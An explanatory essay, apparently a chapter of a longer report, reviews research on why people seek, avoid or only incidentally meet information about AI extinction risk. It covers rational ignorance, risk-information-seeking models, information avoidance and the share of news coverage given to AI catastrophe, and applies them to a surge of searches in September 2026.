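Warnings from AI executives are harder to interpret. When Dario Amodei called for slower development, he seemed to be speaking against his company's commercial interest, which would make the warning more believable. But new rules might hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic, and calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it. A voter who doesn't know which of these explanations is true can't tell whether Amodei's warning should make her more worried or less.

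Independent experts could be better guides, but they disagree. A voter would have to study their arguments to choose between them, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

Somin identifies the same problem with following political activists, since a voter must find activists who share her interests and then check how well they perform. He adds that activists gain status by exaggerating problems, and that voters who know this still can't tell how much to discount what they hear. Nobody can judge forecasters of human extinction by how often they have been right, whereas a patient can judge a doctor partly by whether the treatment works.

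Even a trusted cue is of limited use to a voter who has no clear choice to make. The Californians had five measures to vote on, but an American who believed Jacob Coxon's warning still had to find out whether any candidate in her district would act on it.

### Do incentives change what people know?

*Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (Prior and Lupia, 2008) tested whether a small payment would improve people's answers to political questions. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, Prior and Lupia asked 1,220 US adults from a randomly recruited panel 14 factual questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the candidates' positions on tax. They randomly varied whether respondents received $1 for each correct answer, and whether respondents had one minute per question or 24 hours for the whole set.

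| Conditions | Respondents | Average correct out of 14 | Average among those who follow politics only now and then or hardly at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute per question, no payment | 312 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| One minute per question, $1 per correct answer | 306 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 24 hours, no payment | 302 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 24 hours, $1 per correct answer | 300 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

A dollar is about 6,000 times what the self-interested voter in the earlier example could expect to gain from learning about AI. When respondents had only a minute to answer, the money added half a correct answer on average, mostly by making them try harder to remember. It didn't help people with little interest in politics, who probably had less to remember. When these people had a day as well as the money, they did clearly better than similar people with neither. Still, the average respondent with both the money and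 the extra time got more than eight of the 14 questions wrong.

These results don't show whether Downs or Friedman is right. People learn from a survey question that there is something to know, and from a payment what the answer is worth. Gibbons notes that payment can therefore overcome radical ignorance as well as rational ignorance. The unpaid group with 24 hours is more informative, because its members had no financial reason to look anything up but still answered almost one more question correctly than the unpaid group with a minute. Being asked may be enough to make some people look, although these people had also agreed to take a survey and knew that they would see their score.

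Compulsory voting provides a real-world test of rational ignorance. Brazilians may vote from 16 and, unless they are illiterate, must vote from 18 until they turn 70. De Leon and Rizzi (2013), in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, surveyed 5,562 students in São Paulo in the week after the first round of the 2010 presidential election and focused on 3,236 who were within about 15 months of their 18th birthday. Turnout jumped by 15 to 27 percentage points at 18, but political quiz scores, newspaper reading and political discussion did not.

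De Leon and Rizzi take this as support for Downs, since making someone vote doesn't make her vote more decisive. But Friedman's theory predicts the same result for anyone who thinks she already knows enough. The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from a loss of about 9 percentage points on quiz scores to a gain of about 10 for students who voted because the law required it. Voters in general scored only about 7 points higher than non-voters, so the study can't rule out that voting accounts for the whole difference.

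Other studies disagree about whether getting people to vote makes them better informed. De Leon and Rizzi describe a Canadian experiment in which researchers offered people about $25 to vote and found no effect on their political knowledge or news habits. But the offer had no clear effect on turnout either, so it was a weak test. Bruce and Costa Lima cite a comparison of twelve European countries that found greater political sophistication where voting was compulsory, but those countries may differ from the others in many other ways.

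De Leon and Rizzi describe a laboratory experiment in which participants were more likely to pay for information when voting was compulsory. Such experiments have only three to seven voters. If the others vote at random between two candidates, one person's vote decides a three-person election half the time and a seven-person election 31% of the time, so even a selfish voter has a good reason to learn.

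*If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2016) reports a field experiment around a city election in which people encouraged to vote also became better informed. Being encouraged to vote hardly changes a person's chance of deciding the election, so Downs's calculation doesn't explain this result. A sense of duty or a wish not to make a foolish choice might explain it.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, participants learned more than standard economic theory predicted, but still responded to the cost of information. They seem to have wanted to contribute to a good result, a motive that Downs's simplest model leaves out. This suggests that cost matters even to people with such motives.

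None of these experiments tested knowledge of AI. Gibbons argues that incentives work much better for simple facts than for complex ones. Someone might look up who signed the 2023 statement on extinction for a dollar, but no payment would enable her to settle how likely extinction is.

### What the theories predict for AI

The table compares what the theories would lead one to expect with three facts about searches.

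| Theory | Few searches before 2026 | Searches about survival and jobs | More searches in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance (self-interested voter) | Expected | Expected, because she can use the answers herself | Not expected from her interest in voting well |
| Inadvertent ignorance | Expected if people didn't know what there was to learn, or thought they knew enough | No clear prediction | Expected if the warnings showed people that they had something to learn |
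| Rational irrationality | Expected if ignoring the danger was comfortable | No clear prediction | Expected only if taking an interest became more comfortable |
| Following cues | Expected while trusted people were silent or divided | No clear prediction | Expected if trusted people raised the alarm |

The rational account works best as an explanation of why few people studied AI policy at length. It also fits the reports on September's searches, which mention survival skills but not policy, though they cover only selected terms. The count of searches was higher for an AI takeover than for lost jobs, which seems to go against the account, but the count misses people who look up courses or vacancies without mentioning AI.

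The September surge is harder for the theory to explain. Coxon's post didn't make anyone's vote more likely to decide an election, and higher stakes alone wouldn't have made a search worthwhile for a self-interested voter. The congressional elections, then less than two months away, are also an unlikely explanation. Prior and Lupia note that people's political knowledge rises as an election approaches. That rise is gradual, though, and people searching for "Will AI kill us all?" were probably not trying to choose between candidates.

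In his Cato Unbound reply, Somin predicted that warnings should reduce inadvertent ignorance, much as warnings about smoking persuaded many people to quit, but should do far less to reduce rational ignorance, because they don't change the incentive to learn. By that test, the response to Coxon's warning counts in favour of Friedman's theory, at least for the people who searched. It doesn't show that they became well informed, since many may have read one headline and stopped.

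The surge also resembles what some defenders of cues expect. As Somin describes their view, perhaps 5% of voters follow politics closely and raise the alarm when something is badly wrong, and everyone else then starts paying attention. Few people probably trusted Coxon personally, but his position as an insider and Evan Hubinger's public support may have made him credible.

Some people may have searched because others were talking about the story. *Signaling Sophistication* models voters who learn about politics so that their peers will think they are well informed, and tests the idea in Mexico by varying the chance that peers will find out what the voters know. This motive could have grown overnight in September without any change in the value of a vote. It is rational in an ordinary sense, but it differs from the motive Downs described.

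Concern for other people could also make the searches worthwhile, since the return in the earlier example was $550 for a voter who cares a little about strangers. But then a short search would have been worthwhile in August too. The most likely difference is that in August many people didn't know of the warnings or didn't take them seriously, which is close to what Friedman calls inadvertent ignorance.

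Somin argues that concern for others doesn't make political study worthwhile, because even a perfect altruist would do more good by giving to charity. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, donating the $25 that a voter earns in an hour would save 0.005 lives, worth $500 to her at a 1% weight. To match that donation, she would need to learn nearly everything useful in her first hour of reading. This could justify skipping 22 hours of study, but only if she would spend the time earning money to give away, and most people would probably watch television instead.

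Regional search data could help separate these explanations. If people were looking for information to help them vote, searches for candidates' AI policies should have risen most in places with close races, where a single vote is more likely to change the result. If fear, curiosity or conversation drove the searches, the closeness of the race should have made little difference.

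## Does a stronger sense of danger make people seek information or avoid it?

Fear is an obvious reason to look up whether AI will kill us all, though it could also put people off looking. Economists leave fear out when they explain why people seek information, and instead compare the time, effort and money it takes with the likely benefit. Studies of hazards such as floods and disease mostly find that people seek more information when they feel threatened. But psychologists and economists have also documented many cases of people refusing information, even when it is free.

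### From sensing a danger to looking it up

The best-known account of seeking is the risk information seeking and processing model, which the communication researchers Robert Griffin, Sharon Dunwoody and Kurt Neuwirth published in 1999. Dunwoody and Griffin (2015), in *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model*, explain its steps. They can be applied to a woman who has just heard Jacob Coxon's warning:

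1. She judges the hazard, including how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
2. If she thinks it is serious, she may start to worry.
3. She compares what she knows about the risk with what she thinks she needs to know to deal with it. Worry makes her feel that she needs to know more, and so does a sense that friends or colleagues expect her to be informed.
4. If she feels that she knows too little, she has a motive to look. Whether she does depends on what she thinks of the available sources and whether she believes she can find and understand the information.

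The difference in the third step is called information insufficiency, and it depends on how much she thinks she knows. The people Jeffrey Friedman described wrongly think they know enough, so they don't feel a gap.

The model also separates routine seeking, such as when people watch a report on their usual morning news programme, from seeking outside their habits. A Google search about extinction would usually be the second kind.

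Dunwoody and Griffin tested the later steps with two telephone surveys, interviewing the same people each year. The Great Lakes study ran from 1996 to 1999 in Milwaukee and Cleveland and covered contaminated fish, tap water and damage to the lakes. They began the Watershed study in the winter of 1999, asking Milwaukee residents about flooding and the health of local rivers. People rated how much they knew about the risk from 0 to 100, and then how much they would need to know.

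| Factor | Seeking, Great Lakes | Seeking, Watershed | Avoidance, Great Lakes | Avoidance, Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much people think they know | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.20 to 0.22 | −0.08 to −0.09 | −0.12 to −0.15 |
| How much they think they need to know | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.15 to −0.23 | −0.24 to −0.26 |
| How far others expect them to know | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.20 | −0.15 to −0.22 | −0.05 to −0.13 |
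| Perceived ability to get information | −0.10 to −0.15 | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.11 | −0.11 to −0.15 |

These are standardised coefficients. A figure of 0.20 for seeking means that a person who is one standard deviation higher on this factor than someone otherwise alike on the other factors is, on average, 0.20 standard deviations higher on seeking. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Together with beliefs about the media, the four factors account for 25 to 29% of the differences between people in seeking and 14 to 20% of the differences in avoidance, so most of the differences in both are due to something else.

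People who felt a greater need to know, or more pressure from others to know, sought more information and generally avoided it less. But the evidence that people seek information to close a gap between what they know and what they feel they need to know is weaker than Dunwoody and Griffin suggest. If the gap drove seeking, then among people who felt the same need, those who knew less would seek more, and the coefficients for current knowledge would be negative. They are positive in all five survey waves. On these estimates, a woman who rates her knowledge at 50 and her need at 60 would seek slightly more than one who rates them at 20 and 60, although her gap is only a quarter as large. Interest probably explains this, since people who like a subject already know something about it and keep reading.

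The two studies' results on ability conflict, perhaps because they asked different questions. The Great Lakes study asked how easy it would be to get useful information, and people who said it was easy sought less. Dunwoody and Griffin suggest that these people may have felt no need to make an effort. The Watershed study asked about people's own abilities, such as separating fact from fiction, and those who rated themselves highly sought more. Information about AI risk is easy to find but hard to judge, so people may not look for it if they doubt they could tell which articles to believe.

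People's expectations of their sources may also matter more than the older surveys suggest. In *Understanding the Moderating Effects of Relevant Channel Beliefs and Information Gathering Capacity*, Fung, Leung and colleagues (2026) asked 2,251 adults in Hong Kong what they expected to get from particular sources and how much they valued it. This approach looked more promising than asking generally whether the media are biased.

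Surveys like these can't show whether a sense of danger causes people to seek information or whether reading about a danger makes it seem worse, but an experiment can. Neuwirth and Dunwoody, in *Protection Motivation and Risk Communication*, gave 206 people versions of a news story about an invented hazard, fluorescent lighting that lowered academic performance. The versions differed in how severe and how likely the harm was, and in whether precautions worked. Describing more severe consequences led people to seek more information.

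This result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation for a self-interested voter, in which even certain death hardly justified a ten-second search. But a student who believed the story could act on it by moving to a desk by the window, without waiting for an election. The experiment shows that severity can prompt people to look for information when the danger is personal and easy to reduce. The risk of extinction from AI is not easy to reduce, and most people don't think of it as personal.

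### The pull of other people's expectations

In 2010 the communication researcher LeeAnn Kahlor combined the 1999 model with a general theory of planned behaviour. In her planned risk information seeking model, people intend to look for information if they think that seeking it is worthwhile, believe that others expect them to and feel able to do it. The main addition is the first condition, a person's attitude to seeking information. Someone can worry about AI and feel uninformed but still think that reading about it is a waste of time.

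When Kahlor first tested the model on health risks, it accounted for 59% of the variation in people's intentions to seek information. That figure is high, but intentions are easier to predict than behavior. People who have just said on a questionnaire that learning about a risk is useful, and that their families expect it of them, are likely to say they plan to do it.

Reviews that combine many studies agree that other people's expectations have the strongest link with information seeking, or close to it. *Reduced Risk Information Seeking Model (RISK)* (2022) combined 50 studies and found the largest effect for these expectations, followed by how much people think they need to know and how much they already know. Yang, Aloe and Feeley had earlier found, in *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model*, that expectations and current knowledge alone accounted for a substantial share of the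 differences in seeking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Related to Health Information Seeking*, which covered 89 studies with 62,957 participants, expectations and the usefulness of the information had the strongest links with seeking, while beliefs about the illness and feelings such as fear had weaker ones.

A sense of danger is still somewhat linked to seeking information. *A meta-analytical review* (2024) found that people who saw more risk to their health sought more information but didn't come across more of it by chance. This is consistent with danger giving people a reason to look.

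Expectations may seem more powerful than they are, partly because of how researchers measure them. Someone who enjoys reading about floods may choose friends who do too, or may assume that everyone thinks floods are important. In either case the interest leads to the expectation, but the correlation would look the same if the reverse were true.

Even so, the finding supports the idea that some people searched in September 2026 because others were talking about Coxon's post. Before then, probably few people felt that their friends expected them to understand the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

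Social pressure may matter especially for dangers that people don't see as their own. The 2022 review found that information seeking was more closely related to how much people knew, and how much they felt they needed to know, when they saw a risk as personal. Dunwoody and Griffin point out that social expectations are among the strongest predictors of seeking for impersonal risks, such as damage to the Great Lakes. Link surveyed 1,584 German adults about antibiotic resistance, which many people also think of as society's problem, and found that Kahlor's model applied there too. Adding people's interest in their own health improved the model's predictions only slightly.

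People seem to see AI as more of a danger to society than to themselves, even though human extinction caused by AI would kill them too. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, twice as many respondents considered AI very or extremely risky for society as for themselves.

A gap in knowledge may also do little unless people sense a danger as well. Shakeri, Evangelopoulos and Zavalina, in *The interplay between knowledge gap and perceived risk*, gave each participant one of eight scenarios about everyday risks and analysed 289 responses. They compared a model in which the gap and the perceived risk each add to the motivation to seek with one in which each changes the effect of the other. The second can be written as

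M = aG + bR + cGR

where M is the motivation to seek, G is the knowledge gap, R is the perceived risk, and a, b and c are the strengths of the effects. The second model fitted better. Once it included the joint effect c, they could no longer distinguish a from zero, so a gap mattered only in combination with risk. A person who knows that she doesn't understand AI would, on this view, leave it at that until someone persuades her that it's dangerous.

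Many people told pollsters in 2025 that AI was dangerous, yet they weren't searching for information about it. Perhaps their concern was too weak to count as perceived risk in this sense. A person can agree in a survey that extinction is "somewhat likely" without feeling threatened in daily life.

*Understanding online health risk information seeking and avoiding* (2023) used surveys from February, April and May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fear of COVID-19 consistently predicted information seeking and had no link with avoidance. The model accounted for at least 70% of the differences in seeking, more than twice as much as in the Great Lakes. But COVID-19 was close by, and people could use what they learned the same day, for example to decide whether to visit their parents.

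### Seeking information about AI

Ai, Li and colleagues (2025) applied Kahlor's model to AI in *Extending the planned risk information seeking model (PRISM)*. The results generally followed the model, with the important exception of negative feelings. In Kahlor's model, negative feelings should make people feel that they know too little. In this study, people with more negative feelings felt less need for further information, and their feelings had no clear link with whether they intended to look for it.

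Avoidance could explain this, if people who feel bad about AI tell themselves that they have heard enough. Or, more simply, people who dislike AI may have made up their minds about it. They would then resemble the Americans in the Annenberg survey who hadn't used AI in the past month. That group had heard the least about AI and was the most pessimistic.

One kind of curiosity predicted information seeking better than bad feelings did. Psychologists distinguish the pleasure of discovering something new from the discomfort of missing a piece of knowledge. Ai and colleagues found that people with more of the first kind felt less well informed and were more likely to intend to look for information about AI. The second kind had no clear link with either. This fits poorly with a theory in which people search to close a gap in their knowledge, because the second kind of curiosity is discomfort at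 such a gap.

More innovative people, roughly those readier to try new things, felt less short of information but were more inclined to seek it. As with the residents of Milwaukee and Cleveland, the people who look for information seem to be more often those who enjoy the subject than those who feel ignorant of it.

The study was about information on AI in general, so a person who planned to look up how to write better prompts could count as a seeker. This makes it only indirect evidence on whether people seek information about extinction. *AI at everyone's fingertips?* is less relevant still. It also uses Kahlor's model, but it asked 1,121 people whether they would use AI to find health information, so it treats AI as a source of information rather than a danger.

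Ai and colleagues also measured intentions, and many people who intend to look something up never do. Dunwoody and Griffin note that most people who notice a gap in their knowledge say they would like more information, but that circumstances usually limit how many look for it. Half the public could say in a survey that they want to know more about AI risk, and very few of them might search for it.

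### What counts as avoidance

A person who doesn't look for information isn't necessarily avoiding it. The economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein use "active information avoidance" to mean that someone knows information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Loewenstein said in an interview with the American Economic Association that they were interested in cases where the information is also accurate.

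Someone who skips an expensive medical test may want to save money, avoid learning the result, or both. She might also use the price as an excuse. If she still refuses the test when it is free, price can't be the reason.

By this definition, the low level of searches before 2026 is very weak evidence of avoidance. Reading about AI risk takes time, judging it takes more, and many people didn't know what there was to read. In *Avoiding Trouble*, Kahlor and colleagues (2018) also distinguish avoidance from inertia, in which people carry on as they are. Deliberate efforts to learn less would be clearer signs of avoidance, such as a driver switching off the radio when an item about AI begins, or someone blocking the word "extinction" on her social media account.

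Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2020 that people consider three things when deciding whether they want to know something: whether the information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand the world. Each can count for or against knowing. People seek the information if the total is positive, avoid it if the total is negative, and are indifferent if it is close to zero.

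For AI extinction, the first value is tiny for most people, as the voting examples showed. The second depends on what a person expects to find. Fear gives her a reason to search if she expects reassurance, much as a patient who is fairly sure that a lump is harmless may be keen to have it checked. But it gives her a reason to stay away if she expects the experts to confirm her fears. The third value is highest for curious people, who may read on even though the subject frightens them.

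This could explain how one warning can produce both reactions. It also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits some combination of the three values. To test it, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what answer they expected and how they thought it would make them feel, then see who looked for the information.

### Leaving it to the government

The psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay found a form of avoidance that seems to match AI closely. *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, their 2012 paper, reports experiments on what people do when an important social issue is too complicated for them. Shepherd and Kay proposed that people who feel unable to understand an issue feel dependent on the government to handle it. Because depending on an incompetent government would be frightening, these people come to trust the government more, and then avoid information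 that might disturb this trust.

According to ScienceBlog, the research included 511 Americans and Canadians across five studies in 2010 and 2011. In one, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complex description of the economy. Those who read the complex one felt more helpless, depended on and trusted the government more, and were less interested in learning about the subject.

GOOD's *Ignorance Isn't Bliss* describes another study, in which 197 Americans reported how the economy was affecting them and read complex information about it. The more they felt affected by the recession, the less they wanted to know about problems with the government's ability to manage it, but they didn't avoid favourable information. In a third study, 163 Americans read about oil supplies, and those who felt they knew little about them became more reluctant to learn when a shortage seemed close. The other two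 studies had a total of 93 Canadian students.

Shepherd and Kay concluded that people avoided information most strongly on the issues they considered most urgent. If that is right, a more alarming warning about AI could make people who find the subject confusing less willing to read about it.

The evidence is thin, though. If the 58 Canadians were split into two equal groups, the experiment would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate its size. Shepherd's doctoral thesis, also called *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, presents seven studies of the same chain, but work by the same researcher isn't an independent check. All of these studies predate the growth of concern about AI.

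Kay's broader theory is that people defend the social system they live in when it is under threat, when they depend on it, when they can't escape it, and when they have little control over their own lives (Association for Psychological Science, *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*). A citizen who fears an AI catastrophe could be in all four situations at once, so the theory seems to predict a good deal of trust in whoever is in charge.

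In October 2026, most Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so they may well have felt dependent on it, but this had not led them to trust it. An AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the president would let the companies do whatever they want.

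The poll makes it unlikely that the public as a whole ignores AI risk because it trusts the government. Shepherd and Kay's account could still be true of individuals, since trust might have been even lower without the process they describe. Some people may instead trust the AI companies or the engineers, which Shepherd and Kay's experiments didn't test.

### When nothing seems to help

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator* in the same AP story, said he could do nothing to control AI, and added, "It's going to evolve." He didn't say that he trusted anyone to deal with it. If he pays little attention to AI, the reason would be that he lacks efficacy, the belief that he or others can do something about a danger.

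In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people's response to a threat depends largely on efficacy, meaning whether they think they can do something that would work. People first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore the message if they think it isn't. Otherwise they become afraid and consider what they could do. Those who think they can do something effective try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear, for instance by denying the threat or avoiding information about it. A smoker who thinks she can quit may look up how to do it, while one who has failed five times may avoid reading a leaflet about the risks of smoking.

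This seems to reconcile the two bodies of research. Threat would lead people to seek information when efficacy is high and to avoid it when efficacy is low. People can take precautions against floods and COVID-19, but most have none to take against extinction from AI.

Liu and Chen's *Disentangling the Effects of Cognitive, Affective, and Sociocultural Factors* provides the broadest evidence on this, combining 52 articles on why people avoid information about risks. The last column of the table shows each correlation squared, which is the share of the differences in avoidance that the factor could account for on its own.

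| Factor | Correlation with avoidance | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms that favour avoidance | 0.50 | 25% |
| Feeling overloaded with information | 0.30 | 9% |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 7% |
| Fatalism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Belief in efficacy | −0.11 | 1% |
| Information insufficiency | −0.09 | 1% |
| Worry | −0.08 | 1% |

People with a stronger belief in efficacy avoided information slightly less, as Witte's model suggests, but the link is very weak. Fatalism, the feeling that what will happen will happen, predicted avoidance slightly better, and it sounds closer to Theusch's attitude. The strongest factor by far was social, as it was for seeking, so a person whose friends change the subject when AI comes up will probably learn to do the same.

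But Witte's model is about threat and efficacy in combination, so these correlations aren't a fair test of it. Suppose the model is right, and a greater threat makes confident people avoid information less and helpless people avoid it more. If the two effects are the same size and the two groups are equally large, there will be no overall correlation between threat and avoidance, and there may be only a small one between efficacy and avoidance.

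Studies of frightening messages come closer to testing threat and efficacy together. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on campaigns that try to change attitudes or behaviour by frightening people. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Without such advice they still worked to some extent, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This is evidence against the stronger claim that threat without efficacy drives people away, although the studies mostly measured whether people accepted the advice, not whether they avoided further information.

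The experiment on fluorescent lighting suggests a more limited role for efficacy. Neuwirth and Dunwoody found that severity alone increased information seeking, while severity, likelihood and effective precautions acted together on people's willingness to do something about the hazard. Perhaps people look into a frightening danger whether or not they can reduce it, and need to believe in a remedy only before they act. This fits September 2026 fairly well, when people searched for whether AI would kill them although nobody had told them much they could do about it.

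The kind of efficacy also matters. In the seeking models, efficacy means the ability to find and understand information, while in Witte's model it means the ability to reduce the danger. Someone may be able to read about AI but unable to stop it, or may think a treaty would work but be unable to follow the technical arguments. For AI, the ability to reduce the danger includes both what individuals can do and what governments can do. Theusch can't control AI by himself, but the quotation doesn't show whether he thinks Congress could.

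In Liu and Chen's results, anxious people avoided information more, while worried people avoided it slightly less. Worry usually has an object, such as a lump or a flooded cellar, which gives a person something to find out about. Anxiety can be a general distress that any news makes worse. The distinction isn't sharp, and studies measure both emotions in different ways, but it suggests that "fear of AI" is too broad a term to predict what people will do. *Risk perception, affect, and information avoidance during the 2016 U.S. Presidential election*, a survey of 512 Americans a month before the vote, found that perceived risk influenced people's avoidance of information through the feelings it aroused.

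So efficacy probably explains some of the difference between the two bodies of research, but there is little evidence that it explains most of it. Researchers could test its effect in the case of AI by giving all participants the same account of the danger, telling a random half about a proposal that could reduce it, and then letting everyone choose between a free summary of the latest safety tests and an article on something else. If Witte is right, the people who weren't told about the proposal should turn down the summary more often.

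### Reminders of death

Some campaigners think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of their own death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on terror management theory, the idea that thoughts of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this theory, a person told that AI will kill everyone would pay attention briefly, then dismiss the message and return to her earlier beliefs.

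Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters of 2023. Low searches have too many other possible explanations to be strong evidence of avoidance. Extinction was also the weakest theme in their message test, but the test can't show that fear of death was the reason. Respondents may have found extinction far-fetched, and the researchers suggest that people struggle with dangers that are abstract and unlike anything they have experienced.

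Another observation by Trippenbach and colleagues counts against the theory that people turn away from reminders of death as such. In late August 2025, news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They report that the public responded with exceptional interest and that searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. The story was about a death and would have made many parents think of their own children, so if the theory were right, people should have turned away from it. It seems they didn't because they could picture what had happened.

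Terror management theory also has problems. Many Labs 4, a replication project involving 21 laboratories, repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death increased people's preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it. The project found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers helped design the study. Supporters of the theory objected to how the project handled its sample sizes. Either way, the experiment tested whether people defend their country, which is only indirectly related to whether they avoid reading about AI.

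The surge in September 2026 shows that a warning of death for everyone can lead people to search Google, at least briefly. It doesn't refute the argument, because Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a blunt message can catch people's attention before they dismiss it.

### Is worry limited?

People may also be too worried about other things to worry much about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea of a "finite pool of worry" in research on climate change. The idea is that concern about one danger leaves less for others. If this is right, a family that is anxious about rent would worry less about AI than it would if its finances were better.

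The pandemic gave almost everyone something new to worry about, so researchers could test whether it displaced older worries. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change. Attention did seem limited, since people posted less about the climate on Twitter as they posted more about the pandemic.

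Polls on AI fit the idea that people have limited attention better than the idea that they have limited worry. In the March 2026 Fox News poll, majorities were highly concerned about inflation, healthcare and AI. Few people name AI in polls that allow only one or two answers, but that limit would make worry look like a "finite pool" even if people worried about everything equally.

To test the idea properly, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their worry about AI falls when prices rise. Even if it does not, limited attention would be enough to explain low search numbers, because people can worry about many things and still have little time to read about them.

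### Do people avoid news about AI?

*Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that an average of 42% of respondents across 48 countries told the Reuters Institute that they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. These people will miss many stories about AI, but we can't tell from this whether they want to miss them.

In a survey described by Newsday (2026), about six in ten US adults said they often or sometimes try to avoid stories about President Trump. Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about AI, or about AI catastrophe in particular. Without such direct evidence, the case that people avoid news about the danger from AI rests on theory and on studies of other subjects.

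The Trump survey also shows that trying to avoid a subject may achieve little. Don Cohen, a 72-year-old retiree in Denver, spends about two and a half hours a day on the news. He wishes he could avoid stories about the president but has given up, because he would have to avoid the media altogether. Someone who wanted to avoid AI in September 2026 would have had a similar problem. Most Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, perhaps including some who would rather not have.

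## What reaches people who are not looking?

Most Americans who heard in September 2026 that AI might threaten human survival probably hadn't gone looking for the subject. Researchers call it incidental exposure when people come across information while doing something else, such as scrolling through social media or waiting for the weather forecast. This takes almost no time, which is why Anthony Downs made an exception for it in his argument that most voters have little reason to seek out political information.

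This kind of exposure matters more when fewer people search. By the rough estimate given earlier, Americans made about one search a year for every 3,000 adults on whether AI will take over the world. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher and nobody searched twice, only about 3% of adults would search in a year. By contrast, 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

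Incidental exposure doesn't reach everyone equally. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a German study of chatbots and news, summarises earlier research which found that as people gained more choice of media, the gap widened between those who follow the news and those who prefer entertainment. Social media may have narrowed it somewhat by showing news to people who hadn't asked for it. But some of these people come to feel that important news will reach them anyway, so they see less need to look for it. Whether they hear about AI risk then depends on what journalists choose to cover.

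### How much of the news is about catastrophe?

Until at least late 2024, very little news coverage of AI was about the risks of frontier AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harms and to sort the harms by type. It found 16,312 such articles, and one article could report several types of harm.

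| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

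The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles collected. Someone who read one AI article a week, picked at random from the collection, would come across extinction or loss of control about once every eight months.

The true share could be much higher or lower. GPT-4o found at least 70% of the examples that human coders put in each of these categories, but for some categories more than a third of its labels didn't match theirs. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls. Even so, the sample gives little support to computer scientists who complain in private that reporters are obsessed with "killer robots", as reported in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

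*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, sorted articles from six countries by a different scheme and found that 20% of the US articles on AI's harms covered "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". This category includes extinction, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the 20% is not the share of articles about extinction. Outlets with a left-wing bias mostly wrote about unreliable systems, while those with a right-wing bias wrote more about loss of control and extinction. In the 27-country study, too, right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones (in 9.1% of articles on harms, compared with 6.8%). Yet in 2026, supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important to their vote, so differences in coverage up to 2024 can't explain that gap.

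North American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but the negativity isn't specific to AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles on other subjects. They estimated that 33% of North American AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions and 41% of North American articles on other subjects. A worried article about AI therefore doesn't stand out much to a North American reader.

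North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message. The gap fell to 5 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles with a similar tone. This adjustment may understate the gap, because a warning about AI itself makes an article's tone more negative.

Where a story appears also affects who sees it. A 2019 analysis of 399 articles, cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* ran AI stories mainly in their business and technology sections. Readers who skipped those sections would have missed most of them. In mid-September 2026, the warnings about AI were the top story on the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news, according to Bonilla (2026) in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for NewsBusters, a conservative site that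 criticises the news media. Viewers who had tuned in for other news would have heard about AI first.

None of these article counts covers September 2026, so they can't show how much the share of articles about catastrophe rose. Even the 6,006 articles in *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a report by the media-analysis firm Carma, date only from January to June.

### Whom do reporters quote?

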